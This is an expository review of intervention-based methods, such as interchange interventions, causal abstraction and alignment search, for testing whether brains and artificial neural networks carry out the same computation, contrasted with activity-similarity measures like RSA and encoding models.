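# Intervention-based tests for shared computation between brains and artificial neural networks

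## Interventions, high-level models and what it takes to share a computation

In an intervention-based test for shared computation, an experimenter sets some internal state of a brain, makes the corresponding change inside an artificial neural network, and checks whether one simple model of the computation predicts what both do next. If the predictions hold over many such changes, there is reason to think the brain and the network reach their answers by the same steps. Matching answers alone are much weaker evidence, since there is usually more than one way to get a task right.

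An artificial neural network is a program made of simple units, most often arranged in layers. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives from other units, weighted by connection strength, and passes on a number of its own, called its activity. Training adjusts the connection strengths until the network does some task well, such as naming the objects in photographs. The units only loosely resemble real neurons, but the activity of some trained networks tracks activity in the human cortex well enough that neuroscientists use them as models of it. This raises the question of whether these networks and the cortex also work in the same way.

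*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) opens with an imagined science of the mind in which anyone could record every neuron in a brain and set any of them at will. Researchers cannot do this with brains, but they routinely do it with artificial networks, limited only by computing time. The theory behind these tests therefore developed largely around artificial networks, and anyone who applies it to a brain has to use much less precise tools.

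### Comparing activity

In many comparisons of brains with networks, researchers present the same stimuli to both, record the activity inside each, and measure how well the two records match. These comparisons involve no intervention.

One common way to do this is with an encoding model, a regression that predicts recorded brain activity from a network's internal activity. Suppose a person in a scanner and a network both see the same n images. The activity of the network's d units goes into a table X with n rows, and the responses at m places in the brain go into a table Y. The researcher then finds the table of weights W that minimises

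‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The second penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This method, called ridge regression, makes it harder for a model with thousands of features to fit the noise in the data. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses to images not used in the fitting. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) scored DINOv3, a vision network trained on 1.7 billion unlabelled images, in this way, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen) from eight people. The correlation reached 0.45 at the best-predicted spot and averaged about 0.09 across the cortex. According to *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025),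 a good score supports the conclusion that some of the information in the features is also present in that part of the brain. It does not show what the brain does with that information.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gets by without any regression. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed it because nobody knows in advance which unit of a model goes with which neuron, or with which small block of tissue in a scan. RSA compares each system with itself first. If xᵢ is the pattern of activity that stimulus i evokes, the dissimilarity of stimuli i and j is

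Dᵢⱼ = 1 − r(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where r is the ordinary correlation. The researcher fills in one such matrix for the brain and another for the network, and the RSA score is the correlation between the two matrices, taken over all pairs of stimuli. For this last step many studies, among them *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques*, use a rank correlation, which does not assume a straight-line relation. The number of pairs grows quickly. *Local learning is all you need* (2026) compared several networks with human fMRI on 515 images, which makes 132,355 pairs.

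A high score on either measure can go with quite different inner workings, and neither measure involves changing anything to see what follows.

### Causal models and interventions

Defining "the same steps" requires a way to write the steps down, which a causal model provides. A causal model is a set of variables, with a rule for each that determines its value from the values of others. A high-level model is a causal model with few variables, proposed as the computation that a brain or a network carries out.

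A task from animal psychology supplies a good example. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike in one respect: both pairs match, or both pairs differ. Humans and chimpanzees can learn it, while pigeons and several other species have not shown that they can, and some psychologists have argued that it takes a mind that works with symbols. Geiger and colleagues reduce the task to four inputs, a₁ to a₄, each either 0 or 1, and write the obvious solution as a small circuit. Call it H:

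- s₁₂ is 1 if a₁ and a₂ are the same, and otherwise 0.
- s₃₄ is 1 if a₃ and a₄ are the same, and otherwise 0.
- The output c is 1 if s₁₂ and s₃₄ are the same, and otherwise 0.

To run the model, one fills in the inputs and works forward. The expression Run(H) stands for the complete list of values that results.

An intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. If someone fixes s₃₄ at 1, the inputs a₃ and a₄ no longer affect c, which takes the value of s₁₂. A new stimulus leaves the usual causes in place and changes whatever lies downstream of it, so it cannot show what any single internal variable contributes.

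An interchange intervention fixes a variable at the value it took in another run of the same system. The system processes one input, the source, and the experimenter records the value of an internal variable. The system then processes a second input, the base, with that variable held at the recorded value. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains this with addition. Suppose a network adds three digits, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then the third. Given 1, 2, 3, it answers 6. Given 4, 5, 6, it should compute an intermediate sum of 9. If the experimenter takes the activity thought to carry this 9 and puts it into the run on 1, 2, 3, the network should answer 12 (9 + 3). If it gives any other answer, either the hypothesis is wrong or that activity does not carry the intermediate sum.

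Interpretability researchers, who study how artificial networks work internally, also call this operation activation patching. It uses a value that the system reaches on some real input, whereas forcing a unit to an arbitrary value may produce odd behaviour that has little to do with how the system normally works. Swapping several variables can still create an unusual combination, even though each value comes from a real input.

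### The condition for causal abstraction

Now let L be a detailed causal model of some system, with a variable for every unit or neuron. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues stated in 2017 when a simpler model is a faithful summary of a detailed one, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, extended the idea to the interventions that interpretability researchers use. H is a causal abstraction of L when

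τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that has a counterpart in H. Here i is a change to the detailed system, for instance fixing the activity of two units, and Lᵢ is the system with that change in place. Run(Lᵢ) is the list of values that all of its variables then take. The map τ (tau) translates this long list into values of the few variables in H. The map ω (omega) translates interventions: ω(i) is the change to H that corresponds to i, and H_ω(i) is H with that change made. In practice a researcher writes down an alignment map, which assigns a group of units to each high-level variable and specifies which patterns of activity count as which value. Both τ and ω follow from it.

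The equation compares two results. On the left, the experimenter intervenes on the real system, lets it run and translates the outcome. On the right, the experimenter translates the intervention and runs H. H is a good summary if the two results always match. Setting the inputs also counts as an intervention, so the condition already requires the system and H to give the same outputs when the experimenter changes only the inputs. The condition does not cover changes that correspond to nothing in H, and H cannot be used to predict their effects. Destroying a random half of the units is probably one such change.

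Geiger and colleagues describe a thirteen-unit network that meets the condition for the same-or-different circuit. It has four input units, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output unit. The units of the first hidden layer carry a₁ − a₂, a₂ − a₁, a₃ − a₄ and a₄ − a₃, with negative values set to zero. The alignment map assigns the first two units to s₁₂ and counts s₁₂ as 1 when their activities are equal, which happens only when both are zero and a₁ and a₂ are therefore the same. It treats the other two units and s₃₄ the same way. It counts an output of zero as 1 and any positive output as 0. The map does not assign the second hidden layer to any variable in H.

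### One high-level model for a brain and a network

The claim that a brain and a network share a computation can now take a precise form. Let B be a causal model of the brain (or of the relevant part) and N a causal model of the network. The claim is that a single high-level model H is a causal abstraction of both, each under its own alignment map. Take an intervention i on the brain and an intervention j on the network that both translate into the same change k to H. These are matched interventions, and it follows that

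τ_B(Run(Bᵢ)) = Run(Hₖ) = τ_N(Run(Nⱼ))

Run H once with the change k, and the result predicts the outcome of both experiments.

B and N have to match only in how the variables of H depend on one another. No neuron has to correspond to a particular unit, and the two systems need not have similar activity. For example, the variable s₃₄ might be a firing rate in a few hundred cells in B and a direction in the activity of a thousand units in N. B and N can also differ in any way that H leaves out, such as speed, energy use or how they learned the task.

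The claim is also only as strong as H is detailed. A model with only inputs and outputs is an abstraction of any two systems that behave alike, so sharing it shows only that their behavior matches. The intermediate variables make the claim about more than behavior, so the interventions have to target them.

Geiger and colleagues point out that a causal abstraction relates one causal model to another, so any exact claim about a brain has to begin with a causal model of that brain, which may be wrong. The theory as described above is also deterministic, whereas an animal often responds differently to the same stimulus on different trials. An experimenter would have to compare averages or probabilities and decide how close they must be to count as a match.

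### Telling two circuits apart

A second circuit pairs the inputs differently but gives the same output as the same-or-different circuit for every input. In this second circuit, s₁₃ is 1 if a₁ and a₃ are the same, s₂₄ is 1 if a₂ and a₄ are the same, and the output is 1 if s₁₃ and s₂₄ are equal.

The two circuits give the same output on all 16 possible inputs. Both output 1 on (0,0,0,0). In either circuit, changing any single input flips exactly one of the two intermediate answers, which flips the output. Every other input can be reached from (0,0,0,0) by a series of such changes, so both circuits output 1 when the number of ones is even and 0 when it is odd. No behavioural test on these inputs can therefore distinguish the two circuits.

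One interchange intervention can. Take (1,1,0,1) as the base and (0,1,1,1) as the source, and swap in the second intermediate variable.

| | H | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate values for the base (1,1,0,1) | s₁₂ = 1, s₃₄ = 0 | s₁₃ = 0, s₂₄ = 1 |
| Output for the base, untouched | 0 | 0 |
| Second variable for the source (0,1,1,1) | s₃₄ = 1 | s₂₄ = 1 |
| Output for the base after the swap | 1 | 0 |

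In H, the swap changes "the third and fourth differ" to "the third and fourth are the same", so both pairs now match and the output changes to 1. In the rival, the second variable was already 1, so the swap changes nothing and the output stays at 0.

The thirteen-unit network behaves as H predicts. The two units that stand for s₃₄ have activities 0 and 1 on the base input, and both are at 0 on the source input. Replacing the base activities with the source ones leaves the whole first hidden layer at zero, so the output unit stays at zero, which counts as an output of 1. No other alignment map could make the rival model fit this network. The inputs (0,0,0,0) and (1,1,0,0) both leave every hidden unit at zero, but a₁ and a₃ match in the first and differ in the second, so the hidden layers no longer contain the information needed for s₁₃.

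### Scoring partial agreement

Real networks seldom satisfy the condition perfectly, and a yes-or-no verdict would throw away most of what an experiment finds. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The experimenter carries out many swaps on the system and the corresponding swaps on H, and computes

IIA = (swaps after which the system and H give the same output) ÷ (all swaps)

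If base and source are always the same input, the swaps do nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task.

In the four-input example there are 16 × 16 = 256 ways to choose a base and a source. H and its rival predict different results in half of them, when a₂ and a₃ match in either the base or the source but not both. The thirteen-unit network has an IIA of 1 for H. Its IIA for the rival is therefore 0.5, which is chance level, when the rival's second variable is assigned to the same two units. The network's accuracy on the task is perfect, so only the swaps distinguish H from its rival.

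### Variables spread over many units

In the hand-built network, each variable has its own units, but training rarely produces this arrangement. In a trained network, a single unit usually helps encode several variables, and each variable is spread over many units. This is called a distributed code. Swapping whole units then moves parts of several variables at once.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network has to output "true" only when both of its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are 1. Its two hidden units are

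h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂  and  h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. It gets all four cases right. The natural guess is that h₁ carries the first input and h₂ the second. To test this, take (0,1) as the base and (1,1) as the source, and swap in h₁. If the guess were right, the network would now behave as if both inputs were 1 and answer "true". But h₁ from the source is 0.60 and h₂ from the base is 0.94. The sum of 1.54 falls short, and the network answers "false".

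It would be a mistake to conclude that the network has no separate variables for its two inputs. The hidden units carry the inputs in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees. Rotate the pair (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees and the new coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂. A swap of the first new coordinate, followed by the reverse rotation, gives the answer "true", as it should. In general, if h_base and h_source are the hidden activities on the two inputs, the experimenter installs

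h_new = Q⁻¹[(1 − D)Q h_base + D Q h_source]

where Q is the rotation, D picks out the rotated coordinates that carry the variable, and Q⁻¹ rotates back. The swap replaces one pattern across the whole group of units and leaves the other patterns alone. In a brain, the equivalent would be to push a population of neurons along one chosen direction, which asks much more of the equipment than switching some cells on or off.

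One can guess the rotation for two units but not for hundreds, so Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search to find it. The method keeps the network frozen and starts from some rotation. It performs many swaps, compares the outputs with those that H predicts, and adjusts the rotation step by step to reduce the mismatch. Geiger and colleagues applied it to a small network trained on the same-or-different task with arbitrary objects. For the H that computes both comparisons, the best rotation reached an IIA of 1.00. A search over groups of whole units reached at most 0.60, and the unrotated alignment closest to the learned one scored 0.73. For an alternative model whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object, IIA was at most 0.55.

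These accuracies come from the same swaps the search used to find the rotation, so the 1.00 alone is weaker evidence than it looks. The alternative's failure is stronger evidence, because the same search was run for it on the same network, and a method that could fit anything would have fitted it too. In much larger networks, however, a flexible enough map can find apparent structure even before training.

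*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) extended the idea to pairs of networks. A separate rotation maps each network's activity into a common space. The experimenter takes the relevant coordinates from one network, inserts them into the other, and checks whether the receiving network behaves as the transferred value implies. For two artificial networks, this is very nearly the test for shared computation described above, with real transfers in both directions. Applied to small recurrent networks trained on counting and related tasks, the method showed that the coding of number can differ with the task. The experiment is seldom possible with brains, because researchers can often record neural activity but not set it to chosen values. As a partial remedy, Grant proposes adding a term to the search when researchers can intervene on only one of the two systems.

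### Why philosophers care

Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about what it takes for a physical object to carry out a particular computation. Hilary Putnam's early answer was that the object's states must map onto the states of the computation and occur in the matching order. Critics replied that with enough freedom in choosing the map, almost any complicated object would count as carrying out almost any computation. David Chalmers and others responded that the map must also preserve the causal relations between states. Geiger and colleagues offer causal abstraction as the exact version of that requirement, but how much freedom the map may have is still an open question.

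If one detailed H held for both a brain and a network, the same computation would be realized in living cells and in silicon chips. Philosophers have long discussed this possibility using imaginary examples, and intervention experiments could provide evidence for or against it. The same framework gives a modest sense to the idea that an internal state is about something. In a system that H describes, the units behind s₃₄ represent whether the third and fourth objects are the same, because they carry that information and the rest of the system uses it. They can also misrepresent the objects. If an experimenter forces them to "different" while the two objects match, the system's answer will be wrong in the way H predicts.

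## Why matching activity does not show a matching computation

Consider two systems, P and Q, that each receive two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and hold them in two internal units, so that h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂. The output of P is a copy of h₁, and the output of Q is a copy of h₂. Every stimulus produces the same internal activity in both. A regression can therefore predict one system's activity from the other's without error, and RSA gives a score of 1. (With so few units, RSA has to use the ordinary distance between two patterns as their dissimilarity, since a correlation over two units means little.)

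Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are equal in every stimulus the experimenter uses. P and Q then also give the same output every time. But if the experimenter silences h₁ by fixing it at zero, P outputs 0 on the stimulus (3, 3), while Q still outputs 3.

More varied stimuli would have revealed this difference in behavior, since P outputs 3 for the stimulus (3, 5) and Q outputs 5, but the similarity scores would have stayed perfect. Better stimuli also don't always help, because the two circuits for the same-or-different task give the same output on every possible input.

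*The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves for RSA that matching activity does not show a matching computation. The squared distance between two activity patterns a and b is a·a + b·b − 2a·b, so the score depends only on the patterns. It can therefore be 1 regardless of what later stages do with the activity.

### When similarity follows function

P and Q have the same activity but different functions, and the reverse is also possible. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out when two systems can have the same function but different activity, using a network simple enough to analyze completely. The network has one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, so for input x the hidden activity is h = W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of connection strengths. Replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, changes the hidden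 activity from h to Mh but leaves the output the same, because M⁻¹ and M cancel.

If the two hidden units hold x₁ and x₂ and the network outputs their sum, multiplying the first unit's activity by 10 and dividing its outgoing connection by 10 leaves the output unchanged. But it changes the distances between stimuli. With three stimuli, A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 2), A is closer to B (distance 1) than to C (distance 2) in the original network. In the altered network, the distance from A to B is 10 and the distance from A to C is still 2, so C is now A's nearest neighbor. M preserves all the distances only when it is a rotation or a reflection.

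Whether RSA can be trusted then depends on which of the many perfect solutions a network has reached. Braun and colleagues classify these solutions by what the network minimizes besides task error. If it minimizes only task error, or also the size of the overall map W₂W₁, the similarities between its hidden activity patterns are almost unconstrained. In one demonstration, the hidden activity for a set of items traced the outline of an elephant while the network still placed every item correctly in a hierarchy. If the network also minimizes the size of its connection weights, or of its hidden activity and output weights, the training data completely determine the similarity matrix.

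Braun and colleagues tested the usual scores in simulations that moved networks at random among perfect solutions to their task. RSA scores varied unpredictably among unconstrained networks, whether or not the networks computed the same function. The scores were stable among constrained networks, but a network with minimal connection strengths and one with minimal hidden activity still matched imperfectly when they computed the same function. Linear prediction depended more on the type of solution than on the function. The activity of an unconstrained network predicted that of other networks well even when they computed a different function.

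A system can perform well on new data and tolerate noisy inputs without having the constrained kind of solution. The extra error from input noise depends only on the product W₂W₁, which M does not change. Noise in the connections themselves, however, adds an error that grows with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² (X is the table of inputs), and this sum does change with M. Because synapses are noisy, brains may well be under some pressure toward solutions whose similarities reflect the task, but nobody has shown that a particular brain area meets the condition.

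Nonlinear networks also have this freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image set, then reshaped its hidden activity on 1,024 of the images into a picture of two elephants. Its answers on the training images did not change. Ordinary training would not produce such a network, since it tends to find economical solutions when it starts from small connection strengths. The result shows only that the task itself allows such hidden activity.

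### Equal scores from differently organized networks

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, produced a less unusual case by training alone. They trained 40 small networks on the same digits, 20 with the usual objective and 20 with an added term that pushed each hidden unit to specialize in one digit. Both groups classified about 98.5 percent of the digits correctly. The specialized networks resembled the ordinary ones about as closely as the ordinary ones resembled each other. RSA was 0.961 between the two groups and 0.958 among the ordinary networks, and two related measures did not differ significantly either.

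A measure of internal organization did separate the specialized networks from the ordinary ones. It treats each unit as a point whose position depends on the stimuli it responds to, then compares the shapes of the clouds these points form. Similarity on this measure was 0.958 between ordinary networks and 0.502 between specialized and ordinary ones. In the specialized networks, units that preferred the same digit were also more strongly connected to each other. These networks were slightly less accurate on heavily blurred digits, at 28 percent against 32 percent for the ordinary ones.

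This is good evidence that organization can differ when scores are equal, but weaker evidence that computation can. Bertram and colleagues estimated each unit's contribution to the answer from gradients and did not intervene on the units. The same high-level model might hold for both groups under different alignment maps. The scores are also sensitive to some differences, since RSA dropped to about 0.90 when the specializing term was five times stronger.

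Bertram and colleagues found that, in recordings of 1,139 cells from the mouse retina and 630 from the primary visual cortex, a well-chosen 5 percent of the cells scored close to the maximum when compared with the whole population. With RSA, even a random choice came close. A model could therefore score highly by matching a few dozen cells, and its score would not show what happens if an experimenter silences the rest.

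An untrained network can sometimes predict brain activity about as well as a trained one. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used four standard vision networks to predict fMRI responses to 515 photographs in eight people. They tested each network both after training and with random connection strengths. Some trained and untrained versions predicted the early and intermediate visual areas about equally well, but they captured different parts of the response. Nakamura and colleagues could see this difference only because they broke the score down into the separate patterns of activity that recur when a person sees the same picture again.

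### Brains match brains in ways that models do not

A single score hides a lot, so one option is to use a profile of scores. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann et al., 2026) compared 47 vision networks with fMRI data from ten people who watched over a thousand three-second videos. The study covered 19 visual regions and used one person's brain as the benchmark for another's.

On the usual scores, very different networks tied for the highest score in most regions. With linear prediction, the best networks matched a person's brain at least as well as another person's brain did, but with RSA they fell short. The highest-scoring network, a version of V-JEPA 2 (a family trained to fill in hidden parts of videos), reached 57 percent of the brain-to-brain score in the primary visual cortex, V1, and 30 percent in a region that responds to faces.

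Höfling and colleagues then took one region in one person, say V1, and compared its activity with all 19 regions of another person. This gives a profile of 19 scores, high for V1 and usually lower for regions that do something else. Each region's profile was much the same from person to person, but profiles differed between regions. To test a network, they took the layer that best matched V1, computed its 19 scores, and correlated them with the human profile.

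No network agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. The V-JEPA networks had the best ordinary scores, but their profiles were a poor match for the human ones in most regions. When Höfling and colleagues required a network to be level with the best on both the score and the profile, few candidates remained, and the V-JEPA family dropped out for most regions. The profile matters because a layer that predicts V1 and much later areas equally well probably contains a wide range of visual features, and it is a poor candidate for a model of what V1 in particular does.

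The shortfall may not all come from visual computation. Two people who watch the same clip tend to look at the same places and attend to the same events, but a network that processes the whole frame does neither. The profiles also still compare activity, so P and Q would have identical profiles as well as identical scores.

### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Researchers often fit several networks to the same data and take the best predictor as the best model. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether this works when the right answer is known. They first fitted 20 vision networks to about 4.5 million judgments in which people picked the odd one out of three photographs of objects. The fitting allowed each network a full linear transformation of its features. Several networks came close to the highest accuracy possible given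 how much people disagree, and none was significantly more accurate than all the others.

Each fitted network then served in turn as the simulated participant. It produced artificial judgments with as much randomness as human ones, and all 20 networks were refitted to them from scratch. If the method is sound, the network that produced the data should predict them best. Random guessing would identify that network 5 percent of the time. The method identified the correct network in fewer than 20 percent of simulations with a few thousand judgments, fewer than half with 100,000, and fewer than 80 percent even with 4.2 million.

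The errors were systematic. One network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, was repeatedly the best predictor of data that other networks had produced. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights did not help. Part of the problem was the transformation, which moved the networks' representations toward the human judgments and so toward each other. Restricting the fit made the networks easier to tell apart but worse at predicting human judgments.

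These simulations concern behavior, and Avitan and Golan say the size of the problem for neural data is unknown. Neural recordings contain many continuous measurements per stimulus, which could make the right model easier to find. But the right model was always among the 20 candidates in the simulations, and it almost certainly is not among the candidates in a comparison with a real brain.

### The case for comparing activity

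Researchers who rely on these comparisons know most of this, and some have proposed stricter standards. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) ask that a model match brains as closely as brains match each other, in both behavior and internal activity. The researcher picks a distance measure and computes it between every pair of animals and between the model and each animal. The model passes if a statistical test detects no difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

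A correlation of 0.5 may be poor or excellent, depending on how well one animal's activity predicts another's. By this standard, models of object-recognition cortex in macaques reach about 90 percent of the agreement between animals, while models of the dorsomedial frontal cortex are far below it. Noisy data and small samples make the standard easier to meet. Feather and colleagues accept this weakness and treat meeting the standard as a reason to collect harder data.

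P and Q would pass the test on both behavior and activity if every stimulus had x₁ = x₂. But the proposal does not specify which measure to use, and Feather and colleagues include controlled experiments among the options. One could therefore measure the effects of interventions and keep the rest of the test.

Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose to avoid overly flexible fits by using the strictest kind of mapping that still accurately predicts one animal's activity from another's. They use it to map models to brains and brains to models. They tested the approach on simulated "animals", which were networks that differed only in their random starting points and the order of their training data. The best mapping undid each unit's nonlinearity, applied a linear map and then reapplied the nonlinearity. It predicted activity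 more accurately than ordinary regression and also distinguished layers better. Accuracy and the power to discriminate therefore need not trade off, although they did in Avitan and Golan's work. But even a mapping that pairs single units one to one cannot distinguish P from Q.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, go further and argue that cases like P and Q should be rare among systems that do something difficult. The harder the task, the fewer ways there are to do it, so two systems that succeed should resemble each other inside. They prove a version of this for layered networks. Suppose that two networks solve the same task and that a linear map relates their activity exactly at two neighboring layers. Let d be the number of units in the earlier layer of one network, and m the smallest number of units whose nonlinearity any such network needs there to do the task. Then

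share of units that match one to one ≥ m/d

where a match allows for rescaling. If the layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 80, at least 80 of them have a counterpart in the other network. A further theorem starts from a linear match at the last layer alone. If neither network has redundant units, the match spreads back through the earlier layers, except in vanishingly rare cases.

This would answer much of the criticism if its conditions held for brains. Two networks matched unit for unit at every layer, with nothing redundant, would probably also respond alike when an experimenter silences matching units. P and Q do not meet the conditions, because h₂ does nothing in P and h₁ does nothing in Q. Recognizing handwritten digits is also an easy task by current standards, so there may have been unusually many ways for the networks of Bertram and colleagues to solve it.

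Nobody has measured how much redundancy a real brain area contains, and Yamins and Nayebi list this as an open question. Duplicate units alone can distort raw RSA scores, even when every unit has a counterpart. There is also evidence against convergence in practice, since Höfling and colleagues point out that better performance no longer reliably brings a better match to the brain. This suggests that current networks solve tasks differently from the brain.

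### What a high score does exclude

A high score on new stimuli makes it very unlikely that the match is due to overfitting. It is also evidence that the brain area contains the information the score depends on. This matters for high-level models, because an area cannot carry a variable if its activity contains no information about it. But a high score does not rule out a rival network with the same information, and sometimes it does not rule out an untrained network.

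Low scores have done more than high scores to narrow the set of candidate models. Feather and colleagues list several once-popular models that failed to predict recordings well. These include simple edge and stripe filters for macaque V1, a hand-designed model of object recognition called HMAX for later visual areas, and models of the rodent entorhinal cortex built only from grid cells, which fire when the animal is at regularly spaced locations. A low score rules out such a model as an account of what the neurons respond to, but it does not rule out a shared high-level model, because sharing one does not require similar activity.

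Eliminating networks this way takes relatively little work. Höfling and colleagues could test 47 networks on one existing set of scans, whereas each new intervention in an animal takes surgery, training and weeks of sessions. But the resulting ranking predicts the results of those interventions poorly, and in mouse cortex a better fit to activity has accompanied worse predictions of the effects of silencing. Comparisons of activity are more useful for deciding where to intervene. In the two-unit example, they would show that h₁ carries x₁ and h₂ carries x₂ in both systems. An experimenter would then need only to silence h₁ in each system and see which output fails.

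## Tests that intervene on only one side

Because a brain is much harder to manipulate than a network, many researchers have intervened on only one of the two. Some feed brain recordings into a network, which changes the network's internal state but not the brain's. Others use a network to design images or sentences that push neurons to chosen levels of activity, which affects the brain only through the senses.

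### Brain recordings inside an image classifier

By comparing activity, earlier researchers had matched the early layers of image-recognition networks with early visual areas, and the late layers with later areas. Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, doubted that this showed matching roles, because much of the activity that two systems share may have nothing to do with the task. They proposed replacing a layer's activity with a brain recording. Suppose a network's middle layer corresponds to V4, an intermediate visual area. If an experimenter records a monkey's V4 while the monkey looks at a car, translates the recording and puts it into that layer, the network should output "car" without being given an image.

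Their network was VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. For each brain region and layer they treated the network as two parts: g turns an image into the layer's activity, and g′ turns that activity into an answer. If r is the brain's response to an image, they looked for the table of weights W that brings Wr as close as possible to g(image). They fitted W on seven-eighths of the images. For the rest, they put Wr into the layer and ran the remainder of the network:

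answer = g′(Wr)

Sexton and Love did this with three existing datasets. Two contained fMRI data, one from three people who saw 1,916 photographs from 958 categories and the other for 1,200 photographs from 150 categories. For these, they scored how reliably the network ranked the right category above wrong ones. The third contained direct recordings of neurons in V4 and in inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the object-recognition pathway, from two macaques that saw 3,200 images. The objects in those images did not fit the network's labels, so they scored how closely the network's output matched the output it gave for the image itself.

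In all three datasets, every region drove the network best through a late layer, even V1, the earliest region. When Sexton and Love ran an ordinary regression on the monkey data, they found the familiar pattern of early regions matching early layers, so the recordings were not unusual. Standard classifiers trained directly on the fMRI data performed at chance, probably because they had so few examples of each category. VGG-16 had already learned to distinguish categories by training on a million photographs.

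Sexton and Love attribute the result to feedback. Most activity in an early area reflects simple features of the image, and this part dominates a regression. A smaller part carries the object's category, which IT sends back, and only this part matters to a late layer. To check the timing, they divided the monkey recordings into 10-millisecond steps and used Granger causality, which tests whether one area's past activity improves predictions of the other's present activity. For raw firing, V4 led IT. For the ability to drive the network, IT led V4, and influence later ran both ways. This fits the feedback account, but Granger causality is statistical and involves no intervention. Silencing IT and checking whether V4 loses the category information would be a much better test.

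Late layers might perform best regardless of what V1 does, because early layers of VGG-16 carry fine detail that fMRI may be too coarse to supply. Sexton and Love reply that if a recording cannot supply a layer's state, it gives no grounds for claiming a correspondence with that layer. They also added noise to the network and found that later layers reduced the error rather than magnifying it. When they replaced the brain data with the images' own pixels, compressed to 1,200 numbers per image, the earliest layers performed best.

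The pixel result shows that the method does not inherently favor late layers. But pixels contain no measurement noise, and Sexton and Love say that the early layers do better only with enough data. Their first reply also changes the claim from one about V1 to one about what a scanner picks up from V1. The experiment is good evidence that recordings of early areas contain some information about object category, but weak evidence that these areas perform the same function as a late layer.

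Even a perfect score would not show how the brain computes. Suppose Q from the previous section is the brain and P is the network. Both hold x₁ in h₁ and x₂ in h₂, so if an experimenter copies Q's activity into P, P gives the same answer it would give to the stimulus and passes the test. But P reads only h₁, which Q never uses. The test can't detect this difference because it compares the network's answer with a label or with the network's usual answer, and never with the animal's behavior.

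### Later interfaces with newer networks

VGG-16 is an old network, and the pairing of layers with brain areas depends on the network. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) fitted translations between brain activity and several networks in both directions. The tendency for early layers to pair with early brain areas and late layers with late ones was clearer in AlexNet (2012) than in the later ResNet and vision transformers. The study's scores measure translation accuracy, so they don't show whether the newer networks would name objects correctly from translated brain activity.

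Bosch, Anthes and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation*, fed fMRI recordings into a large language model. Their system, CorText, uses brain data alone to caption scenes that a person saw in the scanner and answer questions about them. It also worked for categories absent from its training. Bosch and colleagues then altered the brain data to imitate electrical stimulation of the cortex and looked at how the output changed. They did not stimulate any brains, so this experiment tests how CorText responds to altered recordings.

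*Mechanistic Interpretability Reveals Shared Causal Subspaces in Brain-to-Speech Decoders* (2026) describes interventions deeper inside such a system, using networks that turn brain recordings into speech. The recordings cover the same sentences spoken aloud and mimed, so the experimenters could take a decoder's internal activity for a spoken sentence, insert it while the decoder processed the mimed version, and measure the change in the decoded speech. These are true interchange interventions, but they act only on the decoder, whose steps need not resemble anything the brain does.

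### Stitching and Model Alignment Search

When both systems are artificial networks, researchers call this kind of substitution model stitching. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) defines it as using a trainable layer to join the first part of one frozen network to the last part of another. The score is the combined network's performance relative to the receiving network's.

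Grant explains why a high stitching score can mislead. Stitching replaces the receiver's whole state, so the map only has to produce one workable state for each answer. The map can also use activity that the source network does not use, as happened with h₁ in Q. Grant cites earlier work showing that networks trained on notably different tasks can be stitched together, and that activity from late layers transfers well however far away the receiving layer is. The second finding is a reason to be cautious about using stitching to match brain areas to layers.

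Model Alignment Search, Grant's alternative, replaces only part of the receiver's state. It extends the rotated swap within one network by giving networks A and B a rotation each, R_A and R_B, which may also rescale the activity. If h_A and h_B are their hidden activities, the experimenter moves the coordinates that a mask D picks out from B to A by installing

h_new = R_A⁻¹[(1 − D)R_A h_A + D R_B h_B]

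A keeps its own values in all coordinates outside the mask. The search adjusts both rotations until the receiving network behaves as the transferred information implies. It does this for swaps in both directions between A and B, and for swaps between two runs of the same network.

The swaps within a network keep the search from using activity that doesn't affect that network's output. In Q, replacing h₁ with its value from another run never changes the output, so the search would reject that unit. It would instead pair h₁ in P with h₂ in Q, because P copies h₁ to its output and Q copies h₂.

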